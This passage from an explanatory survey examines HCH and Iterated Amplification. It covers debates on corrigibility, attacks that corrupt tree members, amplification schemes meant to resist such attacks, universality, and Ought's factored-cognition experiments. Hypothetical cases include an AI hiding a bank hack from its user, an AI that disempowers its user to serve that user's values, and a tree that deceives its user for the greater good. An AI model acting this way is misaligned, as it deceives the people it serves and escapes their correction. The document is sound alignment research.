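Corrigibility is supposed to fix this problem, because a corrigible helper who is unsure what the user would approve of will ask, and whoever they ask will either answer confidently or ask in turn. In weak HCH, the helper can only reply with something like "I don't know what this is for", and the person above must then ask a fresh copy a better question.

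This may only move the problem, because corrigibility could get distorted too. A helper who has stopped caring whether they understood the question won't repair anything, so r falls just when the tree needs it. Zhu reports two strong intuitions that Christiano has in response:

- Corrigibility has a simple core that humans should find easy to impart to powerful AI systems.
- Agents that are somewhat corrigible want to become more corrigible.

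Christiano describes a "basin of attraction". An agent that starts inside the basin moves towards the bottom, like water in a bowl, so its designers only have to get it inside. Zhu gives the example of people who care deeply about the truth. They know they have biases and look for ways to notice and remove them, so their beliefs tend to become more accurate. Similarly, someone who is extremely cautious about whether they are helping will want to learn more ways help can go wrong.

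The story is plausible for people of that kind, but it mostly explains why they would *want* to improve. The helpers who tripled the view count might have been delighted to learn of their mistake, but nothing suggested to them that they had made one. Zhu himself says that an agent's evaluations must also be reliable, and that a corrigible agent that "goes insane" doesn't stay corrigible.

Corrigibility also lacks a definition. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, observed that nobody even knew how to ensure that an AI's answers are informative or accurate. Christiano agreed that, if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that there was no training method he believed would produce it. His main open problems included formalising corrigibility and proving that the basin exists. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic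 about his whole approach if corrigibility turned out to be not robust or not safely learnable.

Even without a definition, Christiano's comments show that meaning well isn't the same as being corrigible. He expected that an AI that effectively pursued a correct description of his own long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. Such an AI would be aligned in a sense but certainly not corrigible. He also said that an AI imitating a human who was simply trying to get what they want wouldn't be corrigible. So for HCH to be corrigible, the people in it have to work for the user and leave the user in charge rather than pursue their own idea of the good, however kind they are.

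Well-meaning humans can also lose corrigibility through the way they phrase a subquestion. Suppose someone in the tree asks one helper what the user wants and another what behaviour would be best according to those values. The second helper has no reason to care what the user says next, and one good way to satisfy the values may be to stop the user from interfering. Christiano called this "just not a good question to be asking". He would ask what to do given that the first helper's answer is only a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for finding out more. Similarly, someone who asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast should also ask for the pros and cons of making it that way.

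Christiano thought that a tree that did everything this way would need more people to reach the same performance. He wasn't sure whether the desire to stay corrigible could survive the whole process, though it looked "doable" to him.

### Is deference unnatural?

Yudkowsky accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. He doubted that anyone would find it by training on human-labelled examples, because he considered deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

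Yudkowsky explained this with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, though it is 3 times 17. He thought such a mind was possible, and even that a fairly simple description of one exists. But the belief conflicts with everything else the mind knows about arithmetic, so it would have to refuse to learn anything that would correct the belief, and refuse to fix that gap in its learning. Training on people's guesses about how such a mind would behave would be very unlikely to produce one. Yudkowsky thought deference is similar, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads to reasons not to defer. He could imagine a person with an IQ of 100 who deferred to aliens that eat babies, but he found it harder to imagine that deference lasting if the person became vastly more intelligent, understood the aliens exactly and began rewriting their own mind.

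One commenter replied that better reasoning destroys a value that rests on a factual error, but that corrigibility needn't rest on one. That is a fair objection to the example of 51, since there is no theorem that you mustn't let other people decide, but it doesn't address the broader claim that clever agents converge on not deferring. Yudkowsky gave pointers towards an argument for that claim and admitted that the real reasons for his intuition were hard to convey.

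The people in HCH never become more intelligent, but this may not protect them, because together they can reason much further than any one of them could alone. If there are good arguments against deferring to the user, a deep enough tree could find them, and the person at the top would receive them as just another answer from a trusted helper.

Christiano replied by separating three questions that he thought Yudkowsky had treated as one. The first was whether people can combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation. He called that "tricky" and could see why someone might think it was the whole problem. The second was how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. The third was whether a model that learns corrigibility in one situation will stay corrigible in a new one, and he said that his approach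 didn't depend on that. Only the first question is about HCH itself, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about it than their long argument suggests.

When asked whether a designer would first need a precise theory of agency, Christiano compared the task to building something for the wind to push, which he said requires only enough facts about wind to design sails, not a definition of it. The comparison would be more reassuring if we had already seen working examples of such a design.

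### Checking one step at a time

If every thought in the tree is small and written down, someone could in principle check each one. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was relying on this and objected on two grounds.

He thought that much of human intelligence never appears in words. Someone who could talk sensibly about Go but couldn't improve by playing it would lack something essential. An inspector would therefore have to judge steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and it's far from obvious what a safe version of that step looks like from outside.

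His other objection was that the inspection would require knowledge that makes the tree unnecessary. If you knew which properties of a single step guarantee that many steps will add up to intelligent, corrigible thought, you could build a corrigible AI directly. He compared the approach to trying to make an aeroplane by breeding birds and combining them into larger and larger platforms, when what you need is an understanding of aerodynamics.

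Christiano agreed that such knowledge would solve the alignment problem in principle, but he disagreed that you could use it directly to build a useful AI. You might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective, and the resulting AI could be hopelessly slow. He also thought that Yudkowsky had misread this part of his proposal. He conceded that anyone with a safe method of amplification could probably also use it to construct a safe AI that doesn't use amplification but needs a great deal of computing power, and called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". He compared it to Go, where an exhaustive search would play perfectly given unlimited computing power, but programmers still had to train a system to get a good player in practice.

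The comparison with Go works for efficiency, because training can turn a slow method into a fast one. The recursion is therefore useful even if researchers could construct a safe AI without it. But programmers could get a slow method they knew was correct from the rules of Go, and nobody has a method known to be correct for corrigible reasoning, even a slow one.

### What small pieces lose

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai questioned whether the tree could remain corrigible if each person saw only small pieces of a problem. Developers may want this restriction partly because some inputs might corrupt the person who reads them. He compared the effect to translation. Translators know far more than they can put into words, and they can't use most of that knowledge unless they see a whole sentence in context.

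He thought corrigibility was similar. When he tried to observe himself being corrigible, he seemed to build a picture of the user, use it to work out what the request meant, and look for an action that balanced the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. Much of this relied on knowledge and judgment that he couldn't inspect. Cutting the task into small pieces produces an overseer who takes everything too literally and often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings.

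The tree could try to learn the missing skills from books, recordings and conversations with people outside it. But Wei Dai asked what the tree would add to ordinary machine learning from the same sources if its members contribute little besides literal obedience. The original dilemma would also return, because large exchanges with outsiders might corrupt them and small ones wouldn't carry enough information. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

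Christiano replied that Wei Dai was asking more of corrigibility than he was. In an example they discussed, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks a bank without knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would probably avoid. In his sense, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thought such hiding was more plausible to rule out because it takes deliberate effort.

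Christiano wanted a core of reasoning that, as the tree grows, does no incorrigible optimisation and gets better at understanding people. It didn't have to start out good at spotting ambiguity. Wei Dai answered that until it became good at this, the system would have to either refuse most requests or keep making mistakes like the bank robbery, and he doubted that most people mean this by an aligned AI. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. He also accepted it as a reasonable response to what he had published about corrigibility, which he described as unclear.

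His reply reduces what the tree has to preserve. That requirement is easier to meet, but meeting it would ensure only that the tree's failures are benign. The members still need enough context to recognise when a subquestion invites incorrigible behaviour, as in the toast example.

Saunders described the resulting trade-off in the same discussion. If the people in the tree see plenty of information, the system could be generally competent but might deliberately seek bad outcomes. If they see only a very restricted set of questions, it might never do that, but it could be too incompetent to keep the user in control. He didn't know whether any setting in between would be good enough on both counts.

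## Could a bad question or a runaway computation corrupt HCH?

The people in HCH may all start out honest and careful, but one of them might read something that changes that. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are talking to. A clever argument for sabotaging the project would count. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), adds blackmail and human adversarial examples, inputs that exploit some quirk of the human mind the way a doctored photograph can fool an image classifier.

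Suppose a copy five levels down is checking a long contract and finds an argument in it that convinces him the user must be stopped. He sends the argument up with his answer. The person above him is another copy, so the argument will probably convince that copy too, and after five such messages it reaches the top. Each convinced copy can also put the argument into new subquestions, which spreads it to the branches below.

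The more copies a tree has, the more likely it is that one of them goes bad. Christiano gave the example of a person who feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Someone who lived to 80 would have about a 3% chance of ever feeling it, but the ten-level tree described earlier has a billion person-days and would contain about a thousand such days.

### How much should each person see?

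Whether an attack can enter HCH depends partly on how much each person reads. Under high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between fifteen minutes and a day to read whatever arrives in ordinary language. Under low-bandwidth oversight, each person sees only messages from a fixed, finite set. People can still pass longer material through the tree, but without looking at it.

Christiano estimated how large that set could safely be by imagining a team that hunts for attacks. Ten people who each try a new message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would get through about 2 million in a year. He suspected that if they chose messages with a little care, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking at random. He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random messages contain an attack, and he felt "pretty safe" relying on that number. He felt "pretty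 unsafe" at 10^30 and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

This estimate was a guess about how a search would turn out, made without running one. It depends on those ten people knowing where to look, because trying all 100 million messages would take them fifty years.

Saunders took Christiano's numbers as sizes for the set of permitted messages and worked out roughly how long a message each would allow.

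| Kind of message | With about 10^8 possibilities | With about 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Nobody can judge a transit plan ten words at a time, so the tree has to follow some explicit procedure for combining the pieces. Christiano tried out a game that suggests how. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees around the left ear, and they continue into finer detail until they disagree about a single pixel. The judge may look only at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater can win quite easily and that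 a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to classify pictures. People at the bottom would report the shade of a pixel, others would combine the reports into edges, and the person at the top would answer "cat" without anyone having seen the whole picture.

That gives up much of the reason for having people in the tree, though it may be a good way to recognise cats. The people are executing a program and may be unable to tell if it has a mistake. One commenter compared this with fixing a faulty translation program. A programmer who speaks both languages can trace the fault by checking whether the output of each part makes sense. People who see only fragments can't do that, because none of them sees enough to know what would make sense. They would have the same trouble noticing that the program was working towards a harmful result.

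People who can read a whole document keep their common sense, so they can notice that a request is odd, or make a sensible decision without first working out a theory of how to make decisions. Saunders thought developers could already build some version of this design, but he read Christiano as implying that an attack would probably succeed after enough rounds of amplification.

Each design has good arguments for it, but Saunders warned against combining those arguments. Christiano was optimistic mainly about the low-bandwidth design, so his optimism shouldn't further reassure someone who finds HCH plausible when picturing people with a whole day to read and think. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks that HCH needs high-bandwidth oversight and doubts that the low-bandwidth version can do very much. His case for HCH's safety is that one can give its members careful instructions. That case therefore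 concerns the version that is more open to attack, and a successful attack makes people stop following their instructions.

### Outvoting a copy that goes wrong by chance

Reliability amplification addresses random mistakes by the people in a tree. Without it, a tree can be much less reliable than each person in it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of giving an answer so bad that it ruins the final result. A tree with one person at the top, ten in the next layer and a hundred in the layer below that would fail 67% of the time.

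Christiano's remedy is to give each job to three copies, who discuss it and each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group adopts the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. If one copy is corrupted, the other two can usually outvote it, provided they recognise each other's proposals as good.

The earlier figures for agents that are right 80% of the time come from a simple majority vote. Three independent copies reach the right answer if all three are right or if exactly two are:

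0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

With five copies, at least three have to be right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94.2%

If the copies all get the same 20% of questions wrong, a vote among a million of them is still right only 80% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a misleading question gives each copy only a 40% chance of being right, a vote among three is right 35% of the time and a vote among five 32%.

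An attack is the extreme case. If ten copies of Christiano read an argument that reliably turns him into a saboteur, all ten will become saboteurs and vote the same way, so taking a vote among them doesn't protect against the attack.

Voting can also fail when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking among them at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, a vote can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, and the 1% risk of choosing it remains. The method also needs copies of roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer bad member could steer the discussion. Criticising proposals also leaves people less time for the question itself.

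### Splitting a question so that nobody reads the attack

Security amplification aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k_0 the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. Christiano hopes that k_0 is below k_A. The group could then split any question into pieces too simple to be attacks, so corrupting the group would take an attack more complex than k_A. Building larger groups out of such groups should raise the required complexity further, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

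Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for splitting questions this way. Its messages can contain pointers, so a person can ask about a document without opening it. Suppose a user asks whether a bank failure helped cause the Great Depression and attaches a 3,000-word account with an attack hidden in it. The account enters the tree as a list of sentences, each a list of words.

1. The person at the top sees only "Was X a cause of Y?", where X points to the account and Y to the Depression. A cause can't come after its effect, so he asks one copy "When did X happen?" and another "When did Y begin?"
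2. The copy who gets the question about X doesn't read the account. He goes down the list of sentences and asks a new copy about each one: "Does this sentence say when the event happened?"
3. Each of those copies has only a pointer to the sentence, and asks further copies about its words one at a time. Most of the people at the bottom see a word such as "bank". One sees "1931" and reports that it is a year. Questions about the neighbouring words establish that it is the year of the failure and not, say, of a later lawsuit.
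4. The year comes back up as a pointer, and so does the year in which the Depression began. The person at the top asks whether the first is later than the second. A fresh copy compares the digits and says yes.
5. The person at the top answers that X happened too late to have started Y.

Nobody has read a full sentence of the account, so an attack that needs a paragraph to work could not have succeeded. But this case was easy because the dates settled the question. If the bank had failed in 1928, somebody would have had to weigh the argument for a causal link, which is much harder to do in pieces.

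For meta-execution to add security, subquestions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano suggested measuring this by imagining a person who picks questions at random, using any method that isn't actively malicious. Half the time, he picks a question and then takes one of its subquestions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, its complexity is

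k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

so halving the probability adds one bit of complexity. Now suppose that every question has N subquestions, and let Q_1, Q_2 and so on be all the questions that can lead to a subquestion Q′. The picker reaches Q′ from each of them with probability 1/(2N), which gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q_1) + μ(Q_2) + ...) / 2N

The subquestion "When did X happen?" might come up in answering a question about the causes of the Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If a thousand equally likely questions lead to this subquestion and N is 16, it is at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any one of them, which makes it simpler by about 5 bits. If only one question leads to it, the inequality doesn't show that it is simpler.

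So the method works when someone who sees the subquestion can't guess the original question, but the helpers mistakenly counted every YouTube view three times because they couldn't guess it. The information a subquestion must leave out for security may be just what a well-meaning person needs to answer it properly. Christiano wrote that there was "no way" his definition of complexity was the right one, and he expected that people could do better.

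He also considered how meta-execution could address particular weaknesses. Suppose seeing a certain unusual phrase makes a person go wrong. In meta-execution, that person would see the words separately, and if people also vary their wording at random, an attacker can't easily get one of them to write the phrase out for another.

An argument that is more convincing than it should be is harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. The copies can check individual steps, such as "Does X follow from Y and Z?", without any of them seeing the whole argument. Another copy can then review a record of the steps and judge whether they should have convinced anybody. Christiano noted that an argument might pass this review, a review of the review, and so on indefinitely. He wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack, since people would still endorse it after any amount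 of reflection. But every reviewer is a copy of the same person, so they might all approve a bad argument because they share a blind spot.

Christiano later added that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

### Searches that find attacks

The tree can also produce an attack by itself while looking for a good answer. Suppose one possible message in a trillion is an attack. Someone who reads a hundred messages a day for fifty years will read fewer than two million and almost certainly never see an attack. Now suppose a copy in HCH wants the best argument about a transit plan, so he has the tree generate 10^15 arguments and return whichever one people find most convincing. About a thousand of them will be attacks. Attacks are unusually good at changing minds, so the tree could easily return one.

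Searching through computer programs carries a similar risk. A copy who needs a traffic forecast might search for the program that best fits past data. That program could be a simple formula, but it could also predict traffic by simulating drivers, or contain a capable planner with its own aims that forecasts accurately until a misleading forecast would serve those aims. The search wouldn't rule out such a planner, because it tests only for accuracy on past data.

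Christiano also worried about patterns that nobody starts on purpose. People in a large group pick up ideas and habits from one another, and those that spread best become common whether or not they help the user. He thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, though he found the subject "pretty complicated and confusing". He was firmer that good sense alone wouldn't keep people from directly starting a search for something the user wouldn't want, because they would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. He expected this to go well mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

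### Would HCH know what its own computations know?

If HCH understood everything its own computations had worked out, a malicious program couldn't reliably fool it. Christiano calls such understanding universality, and he believed that the alignment of Iterated Amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it.

His definition compares a computation C with HCH[C], a tree that has slightly more computing power than C and can examine it. To say what C "knows", he allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a program. For example, we could treat a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules, or treat it as imitating a human player and infer what it believes about people. HCH is universal if, for every C, HCH[C] is better informed than C under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C.

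"Better informed" also needs a definition. HCH[C] can't be closer to the truth on every single question, because even a worse-informed guess is sometimes lucky. Christiano therefore brings in an outside judge. Let E be the judge's expectations, E_HCH the tree's and E_C the computation's. The tree is better informed than C, from the judge's point of view, if

E[Z | F] = E[E_HCH[Z] | F]

for every bounded quantity Z and every suitably well-behaved fact F about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the judge learns that the tree gives a bridge a 90% chance of standing and that C gives it 20%. If the equation holds, the judge goes with 90%, because the tree has already taken into account anything useful that C knows.

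Suppose C proposes a computer design with a back door that would let an attacker take over the computer. If C knows that the back door will work, a universal HCH knows it too. Or suppose C's plan relies on people in HCH being too optimistic about a certain kind of project. HCH would then know that it has this bias. This requires HCH to be well informed about the programs it runs, but not to be cleverer than every possible program.

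This condition is demanding. For example, a program might search through millions of image classifiers and keep one that recognises dogs by a certain curve. The search gives us good reason to trust the curve, so to count as universal, HCH has to understand what the curve implies about a new picture, even if no person would have thought of looking for it.

Even if HCH met the condition, we could conclude only that we don't *expect* C to trick it. C might still do so by chance. The conclusion also depends on the judge. A judge who knows some chemistry that HCH doesn't might foresee a disaster that HCH would miss, and then HCH isn't universal from that judge's point of view.

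Christiano didn't think HCH would be universal if its members could read anything, because complex inputs would probably make some of them behave badly. But small inputs keep people from using knowledge that they can apply only when they see something whole, as a translator does with a sentence. Judges who have that knowledge won't regard HCH with small inputs as better informed than they are. Christiano suggested judging universality from a similarly restricted point of view, which he thought was "probably OK" but "definitely subtle". A commenter replied that we should by default distrust a judge who knows less than we do, and that Christiano hadn't given a reason to make an exception.

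Universality could also help HCH detect its own failures. In another of Christiano's proposals, a second tree filters the first tree's output. It receives the full record of the first tree's questions and answers, works out the most useful way to check whether something has gone wrong, and runs that check. The user gets the first tree's answer only if the check finds no problem. For this to work, the filter has to know whatever any conspirators in the first tree know.

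One reader asked how this improved on telling people to be careful, and whether it would require a lot of resources. The filter has the advantage that the people checking the record aren't the ones who may have been corrupted. But the record may contain the attack that corrupted the others, so the filter needs its own protection, such as meta-execution.

### Keeping away from dangerous questions

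Some people think HCH can escape most attacks by avoiding exposure to them. A philosophy student who studied the problem in 2022 compared picking library books at random with reading books that someone has chosen to convert you. Few books picked at random will change anyone's goals. He thought a levelheaded researcher in a professional frame of mind would resist most political arguments, especially if each message was no longer than a tweet.

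He was more worried about threats. Suppose a researcher in the tree runs a program that searches for proofs, and it produces a valid proof that copies of him will suffer torture unless he does as it says. Being careful might not protect him, because if he found no error in the proof, he would have a reason to obey. The student proposed a rulebook under which people would run no unrestricted searches and would decline questions about politics or decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. He thought these rules, combined with short messages and copies who inspect one another's work, would make the problem manageable, although the tree would be slower and would leave more questions unanswered.

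Commenters found several gaps in this. One pointed out that a short message could begin to convert a reader just by prompting a follow-up question, since the reply can carry the next part of the argument. Another suggested that a hostile AI outside the tree could do the searching that the rulebook forbids, then send in a harmless-looking message that leads HCH to write the attack itself. The student said he hadn't had such opponents in mind. The same commenter also objected to leaving out politics and decision theory, since HCH then couldn't help with moral and social progress, and rivals might force decision-theoretic problems on its users anyway.

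The student had been imagining strange texts that affect a reader the way flashing lights affect someone with epilepsy. Another comment changed his mind about what to look for. The commenter thought the likelier danger was a pattern that repairs itself, because when one person passes it on slightly wrong, the next person's natural reactions correct it. Such patterns would look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour and could arise without an enemy creating them. If so, a search for bizarre messages could miss the patterns that matter most, because each message in them might look normal.

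### Misleading the user for good reasons

HCH might also mislead its user even if nobody in it has been corrupted. In one critic's example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the person in HCH knows that replying "42" will save the world and any other reply will doom it. A person devoted to human interests would reply "42", so a tree of such people would too.

The example is contrived, but the same thing could happen without an emergency. If the user has asked the wrong question, members of the tree may know of another whose answer would do a thousand times as much good, and they might decide to answer that one instead. The original person never misleads anyone in daily life, but that offers little reassurance. The critic compared him to someone who acquires a trillion dollars. His values may stay the same, but he can now achieve things he couldn't before, and he may think some of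 them justify lying.

The philosophy student replied that developers need only a meek research assistant, one that works on whatever they ask even when they ask the wrong thing. The critic answered that people trust HCH because it does what a decent person would do, and decent people aren't always meek. A meek HCH would sometimes act differently from that person, so developers would need a new argument that it is still safe when it does. Blocking replies that stray from the question wouldn't provide that argument, because someone who believes that the world depends on "42" but isn't allowed to write it will look for another way to get the message across.

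The example assumes the person has no room to reply "Paris" and then explain about 42. With more room, a corrigible person would do both and leave the decision to the user. The remaining hard cases are those where he believes the user would still make a terrible choice after hearing the full explanation. An attack could be an argument that he is facing such a case. If he accepts the argument and deceives the user, he may be right or may have been tricked, but the user gets the same misleading answer either way and can't tell which happened.

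## Can hard problems be solved by splitting them into small questions?

A tree of well-meaning people can be safe but useless, like Wei Dai's tree that only does arithmetic. Each member has limited time, so HCH can do hard work only if its members can split the work into questions small enough for one person to answer. Researchers call this kind of splitting factored cognition.

Whether hard problems can be split into small questions affects HCH's safety as well as its ability. Suppose the person at the top needs a design for a transit system and can't find a way to split the job. He can give up, but then whoever wanted the design will probably get it from an AI system trained some other way. Or he can have the tree search for the design that looks best to a copy of himself, and that kind of search tends to find attacks. HCH can avoid such searches only if careful splitting works.

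The toy problems in the 2018 training experiment came with a known way to split them. Most problems that people care about don't.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought (2018) had volunteers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a working program. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed a document of notes and the unfinished code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of them.

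The players solved only four of the forty puzzles, but they didn't have long. The 281 ten-minute turns averaged about 70 minutes per puzzle, and fifteen puzzles got fewer than five turns. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. Some players couldn't have solved their puzzle alone, and nobody timed the same people working without the relay, so we can't tell from this how much the splitting slowed them down.

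The players' experiences are more informative than the score. One player described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, because that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably in part because one wrong line of code remained to the end. Finding a bug like that requires understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough to understand either.

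### Questions about a text that nobody reads whole

Relay players could see the whole problem if they had time to read it, whereas a member of HCH sees only one part. Ought ran a closer test of HCH in seven one-hour sessions with a web app called Mosaic. Groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds to answer their question or write subquestions for others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

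That slowdown doesn't rule out HCH, because the ideal tree ignores waiting time, and in training a single call to the model replaces a whole branch. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that splitting problems seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that it hadn't yet reached the hardest part.

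In March 2019, the researchers began splitting the work of checking answers instead of the work of producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and that answering any interesting question had required extremely large trees.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and neither could misquote it. One was honest, while the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question produced another pair of competing answers, and a new judge with the same reading limit had to choose between them.

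Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. The researchers had hoped that players would develop good strategies as they played, but most of their strategies were too specific to the game's rules and to music reviews. The trees also became very large again. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months, and the judge at the top still hadn't chosen an answer. To make games finish, the researchers had the experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and concede everything else.

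The next experiment was smaller and used about fifty film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, Ought (2020) had an expert write a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

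| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims that were accepted | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The arguments helped, but these figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, using whatever gave the best results for each row. If we instead take the median estimate for each step and require it to exceed 75%, the largest arguments lead to correct verdicts only 55% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

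Judges were bad at noticing missing evidence. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the judge saw quotations that described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that they were older (one had graduated from college), but the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. The same loss of context led Zhu's helpers to count every YouTube view three times.

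Requiring every step to pass makes longer sound arguments more likely to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, but one with fifty steps passes only 0.5% of the time. Asking several judges about each step can reduce the error rate, though the judges in this experiment disagreed widely about the same steps. The researchers wanted to try trees five levels deep and questions about whole collections of books, but Ought's later posts are mostly about forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant.

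The evidence from people is limited. It shows that splitting takes a lot of effort and that useful context gets lost even in very small trees with cooperative participants. It leaves open whether a deep tree with a well-designed procedure would overcome these problems.

### What could ten levels learn?

Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, but his guess was about something vastly larger, a tree whose members can use pointers. The person who had asked him replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked how people at each level would typically spend their day, but nobody in the thread answered.

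If no member of the tree knows calculus when the day begins, the tree has to keep most of what it learns in its messages. One branch might write a short lesson on slopes, another might test it on examples, and a third might apply it whenever somebody higher up needs a slope. The people who use the results needn't understand how the others got them. This is very close to Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, in which people carry out steps of a process that none of them can follow. If Christiano's guess is right, the tree may get its ability from work that no member can follow, which is also what makes its safety hardest to argue for.

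The guess would also be hard to test on people. If each person worked for one day and asked ten questions, even the top three levels of the tree would take 111 person-days.

### Are organisations a fair comparison?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that we hardly need experiments, because companies already show how badly people split hard problems. He warned that his piece was a one-sided rant that didn't reflect his considered view.

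Defenders of HCH say that its members, unlike real bureaucrats, are all trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too. He thought organisations fail largely because it is hard to coordinate people and to describe a task so that somebody can do it well without understanding its full context.

Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants, and her lawyer knows the law. They can talk for as long as she is willing to pay, but Wentworth expected them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law would. He had seen the same thing with designers and programmers at technology companies. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thought they still had no good general solution.

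A commenter who had worked on hardware said ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm, and people will see that only if they know about both. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

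Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets split some problems very well. But he argued that people who rely on splitting to align AI would fail if even one part of that problem couldn't be split.

Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth's comparison ignored two important differences. Copies of one person have the same goals, and HCH can devote any amount of their labour to coordination. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms by assuming that people have different interests. Employees may, for instance, try to take credit for each other's work, which copies have much less reason to do.

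Wentworth said he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people mostly shared the same goals and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which activities were safe enough. They saved most of that time by agreeing that anyone could do as they liked, provided they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Their goodwill hadn't been enough because none of them knew how bad their own risks were for the others.

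Wei Dai answered that working out such costs may be laborious, but HCH has unlimited labour. He still wanted to know why that and shared goals wouldn't be enough. The relay experiment suggests part of an answer. Its players had no obvious reason to work against each other, but they still spent whole turns reading notes. More players could have written better notes, but someone would have had to know which notes the next person needed.

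Shah pointed out that the same model fills every position in a trained system. Designers can therefore put great effort into developing a procedure for working together just once, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this and added that if HCH depends on such a procedure, proposals for HCH should make the procedure much more central, and people should be testing it on humans now.

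Shah also didn't think the relay results should change many minds, because he had expected them. Before anyone played, he guessed that one hard puzzle would need more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players, and that they might never solve it. He would have been much more optimistic if each player had half an hour.

Another defender thought that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Instead of splitting the question immediately, the person at the top could pass it unchanged to many teams. Some would try different approaches while others criticised and compared the results, much as scientists do. If the question was still too hard, this defender saw no strong reason to expect a harmful answer rather than an admission that HCH couldn't solve it.

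Wentworth doubted that more checking would help with the hardest part. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who is good at recognising experts either, and every copy of that person has the same weakness. The person at the top also has to put the question into words, and if the words don't quite express what he wants, everybody below him may work on the wrong problem.

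The defender's reply is more convincing for HCH than for Iterated Amplification. An ideal tree can use a hundred teams for every question, but he admitted that the case is harder to make for a real training process, where such elaborate structures are impractical. This matters for Saunders's split because the tree that developers can show to be safe may be too elaborate to use in training, and the simpler tree they use instead would need its own safety argument.

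### An argument with one false step

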